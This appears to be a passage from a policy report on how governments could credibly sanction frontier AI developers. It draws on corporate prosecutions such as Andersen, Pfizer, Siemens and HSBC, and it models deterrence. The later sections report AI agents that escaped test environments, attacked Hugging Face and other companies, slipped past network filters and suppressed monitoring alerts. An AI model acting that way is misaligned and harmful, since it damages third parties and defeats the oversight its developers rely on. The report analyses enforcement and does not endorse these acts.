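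International agreements often fail because each government leaves it to the others to punish violators. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its own law and risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would happen by default. They concede that this makes the agreement harder to start, and that if one important member left, others could follow. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with just a few major players.

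The model comes partly from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, while American airlines could expand. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The penalty applied to every Mexican airline, however safe, which gave the safe ones a reason to press their government for better supervision.

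In shipping, countries act more against individual vessels. A port's inspectors can board a foreign ship and detain it until its owner fixes serious defects. The EU bars ships that inspectors have detained repeatedly, and the first ban lasts at least three months. It is stricter with ships registered in countries whose fleets have poor records. An owner can register a ship in a country with lax rules, but the ship still has to pass inspection where it unloads.

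AI products are much harder to stop at a border than planes or ships, because inspectors can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is hard to control and expect export rules would have to change. Governments could enforce a simpler ban on selling access to the models themselves, as Italy did, but users could get around it in the same ways, through VPNs and published weights.

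The evidence that trade penalties make treaties work is also weaker than it first appears. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. The success of those treaties doesn't show that a trade ban would make a safety treaty work, although the review did identify enforcement mechanisms as the one design choice that might help treaties in other fields.

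The biggest difference from aviation is that the AI industry is more concentrated. The United States could restrict Mexican airlines because travelers had plenty of alternatives. If a group of importing countries refused to certify the United States, they would lose Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini together, which is what Reynolds fears. They would have to rely on Chinese models, if China qualified, or on their own, much weaker models.

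Such a group might have more power if it withheld the hardware developers need than if it blocked imports of their products. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. If the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments refused to supply an uncertified country, its developers would soon struggle to expand. But all three governments rely on the United States for defense, and they have so far restricted chip technology mostly at Washington's urging, against China.

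## How have governments treated large firms they could have closed?

Britain hesitates to act against the American AI companies it depends on because it fears losing their models. US prosecutors have faced the same difficulty with large companies in older industries. In 2002 they won a conviction that put an accounting firm with tens of thousands of employees out of business. Since then they have usually chosen penalties that a large company could survive.

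### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001. As Enron's troubles became public that fall, Andersen employees destroyed large numbers of documents about the company. Andersen had already paid $7 million in June 2001 to settle charges by its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), over audits of another client, Waste Management.

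After talks with Andersen over a guilty plea broke down, the Justice Department charged the firm with one count of obstruction of justice, according to Brickey's *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (2003). A jury convicted it in June 2002. The SEC's rules bar convicted felons from practicing before it, so Andersen could no longer audit public companies. The firm agreed to stop by the end of August, which in effect closed the business, as Ainslie (2006) wrote in *Indicting Corporations Revisited*.

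The court fined Andersen only $500,000. Losing its clients and its right to audit did far more damage, and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs, according to Hamdani and Klement's *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (2008). Many of them soon found work at rival firms, which also took over Andersen's clients.

On May 31, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict Andersen without finding that it knew it was doing wrong. The justices called it "striking how little culpability the instructions required", as quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005). Andersen had stopped serving audit clients almost three years earlier, and the reversal could not bring them back.

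Arthur Andersen might have failed even if the jury had acquitted it. Hundreds of clients left after the indictment but before the verdict, and Enron's investors were suing the firm for enormous sums.

Defense lawyers argued that prosecutors had killed Arthur Andersen and punished thousands of innocent employees, and that the government should therefore rarely charge companies with crimes. They repeated this so often that it changed prosecutors' practice, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability and the Rise of Deferred and Non Prosecution Agreements*. Even Andrew Weissmann, a former director of the Justice Department's Enron Task Force, later coauthored an article in the Indiana Law Journal arguing for limits on corporate criminal liability (Weissmann and Newman). *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate*, however, applied the usual arguments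 for and against executing murderers to the firm and concluded that its "death penalty" was justified.

Prosecutors increasingly used deferred prosecution agreements, in which they file charges but promise to drop them after a few years if the company pays a penalty, reforms itself and commits no new crimes. In a non-prosecution agreement, they don't file charges. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG paid $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement for selling illegal tax shelters. Convicting another big auditor could have left large companies with only three to choose from.

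### Do convictions kill companies?

For a decade, lawyers argued about the lesson of Andersen without checking what had happened to other convicted companies. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, did the check. Markoff took a database of convicted organizations compiled by Brandon Garrett, a law professor, picked out the publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, and traced what became of each. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the results from a draft of the article:

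| What happened to the company | Number |
|---|---|
| Still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger or name change | 36 |
| Merged or sold on favorable terms | 11 |
| Failed, but not because of the conviction | 4 |
| Failed because of the conviction | 0 |
| Total | 51 |

Markoff concluded that prosecutors had greatly exaggerated the danger and should convict more companies.

The sample is small. If conviction put one company in 20 out of business, a sample of 51 would still contain no failures about 7% of the time. The sample also excludes Andersen, because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares.

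A more important problem is that prosecutors chose which companies to convict. If they gave deferred prosecution to every company that a conviction would have put out of business, the convicted companies would all survive, however dangerous convictions are. Markoff's results could therefore mean either that prosecutors were wrong to think convictions put large companies out of business, or that the companies survived because prosecutors and regulators spared them the consequences that would have done so.

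Markoff partly accepted the second explanation. He advised prosecutors to keep using deferred prosecution when a conviction would threaten a company's core business, as one did for an auditor that needed the SEC's permission to audit. Settlements with Pfizer, Siemens and HSBC show how prosecutors handled that risk.

| Company | What a conviction could have cost it | What prosecutors did |
|---|---|---|
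| Pfizer, 2009 | All sales to federal health programs | Charged a subsidiary with no real business |
| Siemens, 2008 | Government contracts in Europe and the United States | Charged the parent with accounting offenses instead of bribery |
| HSBC, 2012 | Its US bank charter | Deferred prosecution |

### Pfizer's subsidiary

The Food and Drug Administration approved Pfizer's painkiller Bextra for arthritis and menstrual cramps but refused to approve it for pain after surgery because of safety concerns. Sales staff promoted it to surgeons anyway. Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2005.

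Any company convicted of a major health care fraud automatically loses the right to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programs for older and poorer Americans. According to Griffin and Segal's CNN report *Feds found Pfizer too big to nail* (2010), prosecutors thought losing this right would probably cause Pfizer to collapse. It could also have cut off patients in those programs from Pfizer's drugs.

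Prosecutors charged Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., a subsidiary four levels below Pfizer, instead of Pfizer itself. Griffin and Segal found that Pfizer's side had incorporated the subsidiary in March 2007, on the day lawyers agreed that it would plead guilty in an earlier kickback case. Medicare excluded the subsidiary, which had never sold a pill. In 2009 it pleaded guilty again, over Bextra, and Pfizer kept its access to federal health programs.

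Pfizer paid $2.3 billion, including $1.3 billion in criminal penalties over its drug Bextra, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*. It also agreed to five years of extra disclosure and to have its top executives certify that the company was obeying the law.

CNN put Pfizer's $2.3 billion total penalty at about three months of the company's profit. Comparing the penalty with what Pfizer gained is a better test of deterrence. Pfizer made $1.7 billion in profit from Bextra, more than half of it from uses the FDA had rejected, so the illegal promotion was worth at least $850 million. The $1.3 billion penalty for Bextra outweighs that gain only if the chance of punishment is above 65%. Using the full $2.3 billion, which also covered other drugs, lowers the required chance to 37%. Fraud of this kind can easily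 stay hidden, and whistleblowers' lawsuits started this investigation.

Pfizer's conduct during an earlier case is further evidence that fines alone did not deter it. In 2004 its newly acquired subsidiary Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to illegally promoting another drug. Mike Loucks, the federal prosecutor in the Bextra case, said Pfizer was breaking the same laws elsewhere in its business while it was settling the Warner-Lambert case with his office. He told CNN he worried that even $2 billion in penalties might be just a cost of doing business.

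Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services later looked for targets, such as executives, whose exclusion wouldn't interrupt anyone's supply of medicine. Lewis Morris, the top lawyer in the department's inspector general's office, told Pharmaceutical Executive that the government would increasingly ban executives from the industry and make companies give up exclusive rights to drugs. In 2011 the department made its first attempt to exclude the head of a large drug company without convicting him. It moved against Howard Solomon of Forest Laboratories, who faced no criminal charges, but gave up within months.

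### Siemens and the word "bribery"

The German engineering company Siemens paid foreign officials $805.5 million intended at least partly as bribes between 2001 and 2007, according to the Department of Justice's *Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty* (2008). Matthew Friedrich, who announced the case for the department, said bribery had been "standard operating procedure" for much of the company. He had also worked on the government's Supreme Court brief in the Andersen case.

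Yet prosecutors charged the parent company with keeping false books and having inadequate internal controls, not with bribery. Two subsidiaries, in Bangladesh and Venezuela, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials. The choice of charges against the parent mattered because European Union law then required governments to exclude companies convicted of corruption from public contracts. Mark Mendelsohn, a senior US prosecutor, later acknowledged that this rule made settlements harder to reach, according to FCPA Professor's *Random Musings* (2010), a blog post on foreign bribery law.

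When the Department of Justice prosecuted Siemens, it told the court in the *Department's Sentencing Memorandum* that prosecutors had considered "the risk of debarment and exclusion from government contracts". The parent company agreed to pay a fine of $448.5 million, well below the $1.35 billion to $2.7 billion that the sentencing guidelines suggested. Prosecutors justified the lower fine partly by the company's cooperation and its payments in other cases. Siemens paid about $1.6 billion in total, including payments to German authorities and the SEC.

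On the day of the plea, the US Defense Logistics Agency formally found that Siemens was still a responsible contractor. It cited the company's thorough internal investigation, reforms and cooperation, according to the law firm Willkie (2008). Within a year, Siemens units had won several dozen contracts under the federal economic stimulus program, including one from the Justice Department, the trade publication Reliable Plant reported.

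Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner, who studied foreign bribery cases, argued that the government treats some contractors as too big to debar. They cited BAE Systems, then Europe's largest defense contractor, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to making false statements rather than bribery. The Justice Department denied writing settlements to prevent debarment, according to Corporate Crime Reporter. However, its Siemens memorandum shows that the prospect of debarment at least influenced the result.

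Siemens had a good case for keeping its contracts under the ordinary debarment rules because it had replaced most of its top managers and let outside lawyers examine its operations worldwide. It was still excluded from some work. In a 2009 settlement with the World Bank, which finances projects in poorer countries, Siemens agreed not to bid on the bank's projects for two years, and the bank debarred its Russian subsidiary for up to four. This was a real penalty, but it didn't endanger the company.

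### HSBC and the threat of a hearing

HSBC, a British bank, admitted in 2012 that it had failed to control money laundering and had helped customers evade US sanctions. Drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through its American bank. HSBC had removed the names of Iran and other countries from payment messages so American banks wouldn't block the payments.

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, gives the best account of the Justice Department's decision on HSBC and reproduces emails from the Treasury. By early September 2012, the department's money-laundering section had recommended asking HSBC to plead guilty. The Comptroller of the Currency's office told other agencies that if the bank did so, the office would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking its US charter, and that it could not rule out a hearing.

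British officials objected. On September 10, George Osborne, the finance minister, warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve in a letter that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble to other banks, especially in Europe and Asia. The next day, staff of the British bank regulator told the American agencies that even the threat of losing the charter "could result in a global financial disaster".

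On November 7, Attorney General Eric Holder offered HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement. The bank signed it on December 11 and paid about $1.92 billion, roughly five weeks of its pretax profit. The staff report concludes that Holder and other leaders overruled the recommendation because they feared the effect on the financial system.

The Republican staff were criticizing a Democratic administration, and their committee never adopted the report. They had only the Treasury's emails, because the Justice Department did not hand over its records. But the emails show that officials discussed this fear at length while deciding. Holder himself told the Senate in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. In May he said that people had misunderstood him and that banks were "not too big to jail".

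Officials feared that a criminal case against HSBC would harm the financial system, but they had no good estimate of how much. When prosecutors asked the Treasury, it said it could not offer a meaningful assessment. Revocation was not certain either, because the law left the decision to the Comptroller for this type of offense. But the British regulator feared that customers and other banks would abandon HSBC as soon as they learned a hearing was possible, in which case a later decision not to revoke would not have helped.

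### Convictions with permission to continue

Prosecutors soon showed that they could convict a large bank if regulators agreed beforehand to keep it open. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014. In May 2015, Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays, the Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS pleaded guilty to manipulating currency markets or interest rates. All seven kept their banking licenses. The SEC also gave the five banks that pleaded guilty in 2015 waivers from penalties that its rules attach to a conviction, such as losing access to a faster way to sell securities. Commissioner Kara Stein objected that repeated waivers had made such penalties meaningless for large banks. TD Bank also kept its charter after pleading guilty in 2024.

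These cases, unlike HSBC's, show that a conviction alone doesn't destroy a large bank. They fit both explanations of Markoff's results. Most companies need no license that depends on a clean record, so prosecutors can convict them with little risk of destroying them. Companies that do need one survive when officials leave it in place.

American AI developers have no such license to lose, so a conviction would probably not close one with enough private customers the way it closed Andersen. Losing customers before the verdict might be the greater danger. Andersen's clients left early because they needed an auditor whose signature would still be valid the following year, and four other firms could supply one. A company that builds products on an AI model might likewise switch to a rival if it thought a prosecution would take the model away.

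### Are large firms treated more gently?

Most organizations that US federal courts convict are small companies. Between 1992 and 2021, the courts sentenced 4,946 organizations, according to the US Sentencing Commission. About 70% had fewer than 50 employees and 92% were privately owned. In a 2014 book on corporate prosecutions, Garrett counted 255 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2012, more than half of them with public companies. In about two-thirds of these cases, prosecutors charged no individual employees.

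Factors other than size could explain the difference. A large company can offer prosecutors an expensive internal investigation and a new compliance department, while a company with five employees may have little to offer, especially if its owner committed the crime. A fair comparison would match large and small companies with similar offenses and cooperation, which the raw counts don't do.

Federal agencies publish the number of contractors they debar but don't break it down by company size, so nobody can reliably calculate separate rates for large and small firms. In 2002 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a rougher count using 43 of the largest federal contractors, which had together paid about $3.4 billion in fines, settlements and restitution since 1990. The government had suspended or debarred only one of them, General Electric, for five days.

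Agencies have since excluded several large contractors for longer, though usually not completely:

- **Boeing:** The Air Force suspended three of its space units in 2003 for obtaining a competitor's documents, and took away rocket launches worth about $1 billion. The suspension lasted 20 months, but the Air Force waived it for some launches it considered essential.
- **BP:** The Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts in November 2012, after it agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill. The suspension lasted more than 15 months, but BP could complete its existing contracts.

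Agencies have excluded large contractors from new work, or excluded only the unit at fault, but kept buying what they could not easily get elsewhere.

### What repeat offending can tell us

Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in October 2021 that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. Because this is a share of settlements rather than of companies, a few very large companies that settle repeatedly can account for much of it, even if most companies never reoffend.

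A company's record is also hard to define. In January 2018, a month after HSBC's agreement expired, the bank entered another one over fraud in its currency trading. But that fraud occurred in 2010 and 2011, before the first agreement, so it doesn't show that the agreement failed to deter HSBC. In 2024, Siemens Energy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to misusing competitors' confidential bids and agreed to pay $104 million, as Safwat reported in *Siemens Energy to Pay $104 Million Criminal Penalty*. Siemens owned the business at the time of the misconduct in 2019 but later spun it off. Whether Siemens is a repeat offender depends on whether the offense counts against the parent company or the business it spun off.

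Researchers see only the offenses that officials detect, and penalties can change the share detected. Suppose an outside monitor halves a company's violations but doubles the chance that officials discover each one. Officials would record as many violations as before, so the monitor would appear to have had no effect. Weak enforcement can make a company look more law-abiding than it is, because violations go unrecorded when nobody inspects.

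The effect on other companies is even harder to measure, because there is no record of the crimes that managers decided not to commit. Andersen's collapse should have frightened other auditors, but any improvement in audits after 2002 could instead have come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed a month after the verdict and which put auditors under a new regulator. The Justice Department had not tried to measure the effects of its own agreements, and GAO found in 2009 that it had no way to assess how much they helped to fight corporate crime.

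Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, also found the limited evidence inconclusive, mainly because we know little about undetected violations. Coffee still thinks today's penalties are too weak. Even record fines seldom move a company's share price, and some companies have gained far more from a violation than they paid for it. HSBC's shares rose on the day it announced its settlement, perhaps because investors were relieved that it would keep its American business.

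A company's market value isn't enough to show whether a penalty would deter lawbreaking either, because the people who decide to break the law may not bear much of the penalty. Shareholders pay the fine, and Coffee argues that senior managers are the hardest group to deter. He would reduce their incentive pay when their company is convicted, but he opposes dissolving the company because he thinks that would hurt powerless people more than any current penalty does.

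Threatening a company's existence may also discourage it from investigating itself. Some scholars, including Hamdani and Klement, argue that very harsh penalties can lead companies to monitor their employees less, because any crime they find and report could bring such severe punishment. An AI developer that expected to lose its business if it reported a dangerous incident would have a similar reason not to look for one. This problem is greatest where regulators rely on companies to report their own failures, as they do in California, New York and the European Union.

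## When is the threat believable against a national champion?

A threat to exclude a developer from the market is credible only if the government would still prefer to carry it out after the threat has failed to prevent a violation. A developer tempted to break a rule will find this hardest to predict if it is a national champion, a firm whose success its government treats as a national interest, because excluding it would also hurt the government.

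### A game in two steps

The problem is a game with two moves. The developer moves first and either follows the rule or breaks it. If officials prove a violation, the government then decides whether to impose the sanction.

By that point, no punishment can undo the violation. Let *B* be what the government gains by punishing and *C* what it loses. The gain is mostly future compliance, by this developer and by others that are watching, plus the end of any danger that is still going on. The loss includes the developer's technical capability, its taxes and jobs, the services people get from it, and the country's standing against its rivals. The government punishes when

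*B* > *C*

The developer can work this out before it acts. If it is sure that *C* is larger, it will break the rule whenever it benefits from doing so, however harsh the statutory penalty. A government can sincerely promise to close any violator and then no longer want to once there is one. The British officials who objected to prosecuting HSBC were arguing that *C* was too large.

The small number of frontier developers lowers *B*, because punishing one sets an example for only a handful of others, whereas a health inspector who closes one restaurant warns thousands. But *B* could still be large if punishment prevents even one violation that would have led to a catastrophe. The government also gains from ending a danger even if no other company is deterred, so it has more reason to take a dangerous model offline than to punish a developer for a danger the developer has already fixed.

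A developer rarely knows *B* and *C* exactly, so it has to treat the government's decision as a matter of chance. Earlier, *u* stood for the actual chance that a regulator uses a sanction after proving a violation. Let *q* be the developer's own estimate of that chance. Deterrence depends on the estimate, so *q* takes the place of *u* in the earlier condition for a developer to comply:

*G* < *d* × *q* × *L*

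As before, *G* is the gain from the violation. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| | Permanent closure | Temporary suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the developer (*L*) | $500 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of detection and proof (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer's estimate that the government would act (*q*) | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss | $5 billion | $6 billion |

The suspension would cost the developer one twenty-fifth as much as closure, but it deters slightly more because the developer thinks it is 30 times as likely. The ranking would reverse if the developer put the chance of closure at 3% instead of 2%, which would raise its expected loss from closure to $7.5 billion. Nobody can reliably tell 2% from 3% for something that has never happened. The example still shows that a legislature gains no deterrence by making a penalty 25 times as large if developers then think it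 is one twenty-fifth as likely.

### What makes a government more or less willing

A government gives up less by punishing a developer if another domestic developer is nearly as good. The threat is therefore more credible in the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make leading models. When the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic in February, it had a new agreement with OpenAI the same day. In a country with only one serious developer, such as France with Mistral, closing that developer would mean giving up the national industry.

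Even in the United States, the threat is believable against only one developer at a time. If all three broke the same rule, the government could hardly exclude them all, so a developer may feel safer breaking a rule that its competitors are breaking too. Each closure would also make the next one harder, much as losing Arthur Andersen made it riskier to convict another big auditor.

Dependence on a developer's products makes the government less willing to punish it, and that dependence is likely to grow as agencies, hospitals and companies use AI for more of their work. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude because it was using the model in a war. Dependence delayed that exclusion but did not prevent it. Few hospitals or banks, however, would accept even a delayed shutdown of a system they rely on every day. Suspending only the newest model avoids much of this disruption because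 customers can go back to the previous one, as Fable 5's users did in June.

Of his reasons for restraint, President Trump has been most open about competition with China. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that he delayed an order creating a voluntary reporting system for advanced models because he did not want to threaten America's lead. In late September, after OpenAI disclosed new incidents, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

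The same rivalry can make a government harsher. Officials worried in the spring that Anthropic's Mythos might reach China through a foreign customer, and this helped sour relations before the June order. A developer that let Chinese spies steal a model's weights would damage the lead that the government's restraint is supposed to protect. Competition with China therefore protects a developer that skips safety tests from sanctions more than it protects one with poor security.

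Closing a large developer would also hurt many investors besides its own shareholders. Most of Anthropic's spending commitments are expected revenue for chipmakers, cloud companies and data center builders, and some of those firms have borrowed in anticipation of it. A stock-market listing spreads the risk to pension funds and ordinary savers, and those savers can vote against a government that closes the company. Markets can absorb a short suspension much more easily.

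AI companies can also organize quickly against rules they dislike. On July 24, three days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, many of them published an open letter urging the US government not to ban models with published weights. The first signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta; OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not sign (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*).

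Companies have less reason to unite when the government punishes only one of them, because the others may win that company's customers. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, supplied the report that led to the June order. Lobbying is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to a licensing law than to a sanction against a single developer.

A government may also be unwilling to punish a violation it wanted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without warrants. When customers sued, Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity in 2008. An AI developer that skipped a safety test to deliver a military model on time could expect similar sympathy, at least from the officials who had asked for the model. The Pentagon quarreled with Anthropic because it thought the company placed too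 many restrictions on its model.

Governments sometimes punish a national champion despite the costs. Didi dominated ride-hailing in China and had just raised $4.4 billion from investors in New York when Chinese regulators ordered app stores to remove its apps in July 2021, citing violations in its handling of personal data. The apps did not return until January 2023. But people who already had the app could keep using it, so the regulators punished the company without stopping the service.

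### What the sanctions on Anthropic reveal

Governments do sometimes act against their leading AI developers, as the US did when it sanctioned Anthropic twice in 2026. The Pentagon acted over a contract dispute, and the Commerce Department over a security flaw whose seriousness Anthropic contests. Neither accused the company of breaking an AI safety law. These cases show that the government will accept some downsides to discipline a national champion, but not how it would respond to a proven safety violation.

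The harm from the June order went beyond Anthropic. The administration had made selling American AI abroad a central goal. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, warned that this goal could suffer as other countries grew frustrated with American technology and sought their own. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the export program "is no longer relevant to decision makers".

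*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had promised to free the industry from red tape. The administration accepted this contradiction, but only for 18 days. A suspension is easier to threaten than closure partly because officials can end it when it becomes too damaging.

The quick reversal also makes the policy hard to predict. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that nobody knew why the administration had drawn the line where it did or whether the line would move.

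Unpredictability can weaken deterrence even if it makes sanctions more likely. Let *r* be the chance that the government sanctions a developer that has followed the rules. Compliance then protects the developer only to the extent that it lowers the risk, and the condition becomes

*G* < (*d* × *q* − *r*) × *L*

In the example above, the temporary suspension had an expected cost of $6 billion. Complying saves a developer only $4 billion if it still has a 10% chance of the same suspension, and nothing if that chance is 30%.

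Developers have nonetheless taken the government's threats seriously. By July, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had received official approval before their wide release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers in June, it said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The companies evidently do not treat *q* as zero for a short suspension, though their estimate for permanent closure could still be close to zero.

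### How officials responded to the Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face was a better test of how officials treat a safety failure. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to them. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint counted about 17,600 hostile actions. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

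The White House began by watching. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, it was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. State officials and members of Congress took more formal steps:

- In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). All 15 were Republicans, and the White House was pursuing voluntary cooperation the same day, according to Park, on the news site Forkast.
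- On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over its alleged lack of oversight.
- In September, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.
- Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in September and sued on November 16.

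As described earlier, Bonta is seeking penalties, surrender of profits and an order to stop the alleged practices. He also wants OpenAI to end what he calls a public nuisance and return any money or property it obtained improperly. Xinhua's list of remedies does not include suspending OpenAI's models or banning the company from doing business.

An order to stop the practices could still work like a partial suspension. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. If a judge forbade this, OpenAI might have to halt some of its research until it met the judge's conditions, while ChatGPT stayed available. The judge would have to draft the order carefully, because researchers often need to remove a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be. A complete ban on such tests would make it harder to discover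 dangers before release.

Bonta may also have power over OpenAI through a 2025 agreement. He allowed the company to restructure in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a Politico report. A court may be quicker to enforce that agreement than to decide how public nuisance law applies to AI agents.

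The European Commission's warning about recalls and the emergency powers proposed in Congress concerned AI developers in general, not OpenAI alone. Whether US officials privately considered suspending OpenAI's research is unknown.

OpenAI instead paused some of its own development work after the July attack and again on September 25. The second pause followed an incident five days earlier in which an agent escaped from a test and reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filters. This time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and said it would start a new one with more safeguards.

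The September pause covered training, evaluation and some other internal use of the latest models, but customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers. It ended on October 1. By pausing voluntarily, OpenAI reduced what the government could have gained from ordering it to stop. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, whereas the operator of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant needed the regulator's approval to restart.

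### Why did Anthropic get the harsher treatment?

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hackers might misuse a released model | Unreleased models attacked another company |
| First formal step by officials | The day after Amazon's chief executive told them of the flaw | About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement |
| Main officials involved | Commerce Department | State attorneys general |
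| Effect on models | Commerce took two models offline, one of them for 18 days | OpenAI paused training by its own choice |

Political conflict is the most obvious explanation. Anthropic had already fought the Pentagon in public and in court. The digital-rights group EFF calls the Pentagon's sanctions clear retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal to drop its restrictions, and describes the June order as a further step in the administration's "war on Anthropic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues more cautiously that the hostile relationship made it hard to tell a real safety concern from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

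Later events fit this explanation less well. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three companies during tests (Zimmermann, 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*). The administration could have used this as a pretext to take Claude offline again, but there is no public sign that it did. OpenAI's political allies did not fully protect it, since Republican attorneys general were among the first to pursue it.

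Another possibility is that officials had better legal tools against Anthropic. An export control suits a model that foreigners are already using, even if the law on remote access is uncertain. It is much less useful against an attack from inside an American company's laboratory, because cutting off foreign customers would not keep the agents off the internet.

Legal limits are a good explanation for what the states did. Gaps in their AI laws left officials relying on consumer protection law and lawsuits, according to MIT Technology Review, as summarized by Newsroom America. Barmann (2026) noted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive federal bill still had not passed, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

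They are a weaker explanation for what the federal government did. The Commerce Department had used an uncertain power against Anthropic within a day. It could have tried a similar letter restricting foreign employees' access to OpenAI's experimental models, which would have disrupted the company's research and pressured it to accept conditions. The administration may have judged that this would not make anyone safer, or may not have wanted to confront OpenAI.

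The less severe case seems to have drawn the harsher response. The worry about Fable 5 was what a hacker might do with it, whereas OpenAI's agents had actually attacked another company, Hugging Face. Altman called the attack the most severe event OpenAI had seen. The response makes more sense if officials were concerned mainly with continuing danger, because anyone could use Fable 5 when they acted, but the attack was over by the time the public heard of it.

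Even so, the danger at OpenAI had not clearly ended. According to Boone, the company reported in early October, days after its second pause, that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. By then, officials who wanted to remove a continuing danger had good reason to consider an order.

The administration attributes its different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI to how well each cooperated. A senior official blamed the June order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). OpenAI had agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 when officials asked, and it paused its own training after the attack on Hugging Face.

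According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, Anthropic rejects this account and says the government never genuinely asked it to cooperate. OpenAI also had the advantage of having just seen what happened to Anthropic.

California disputes OpenAI's reputation for cooperation. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, although Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical reports.

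The difference in legal tools and the administration's view of who was cooperating explain most of the pattern, but political hostility probably made officials less patient with Anthropic. Two cases are too few to separate these causes. A developer would reasonably conclude from them that it should do what federal officials ask as soon as they ask. This gives it a much weaker incentive to prevent accidents, because if cooperating after an accident is enough to avoid a suspension, a careless developer can plan to cooperate once it is caught. Similarly, a nuclear operator can usually keep its license by agreeing to repairs.

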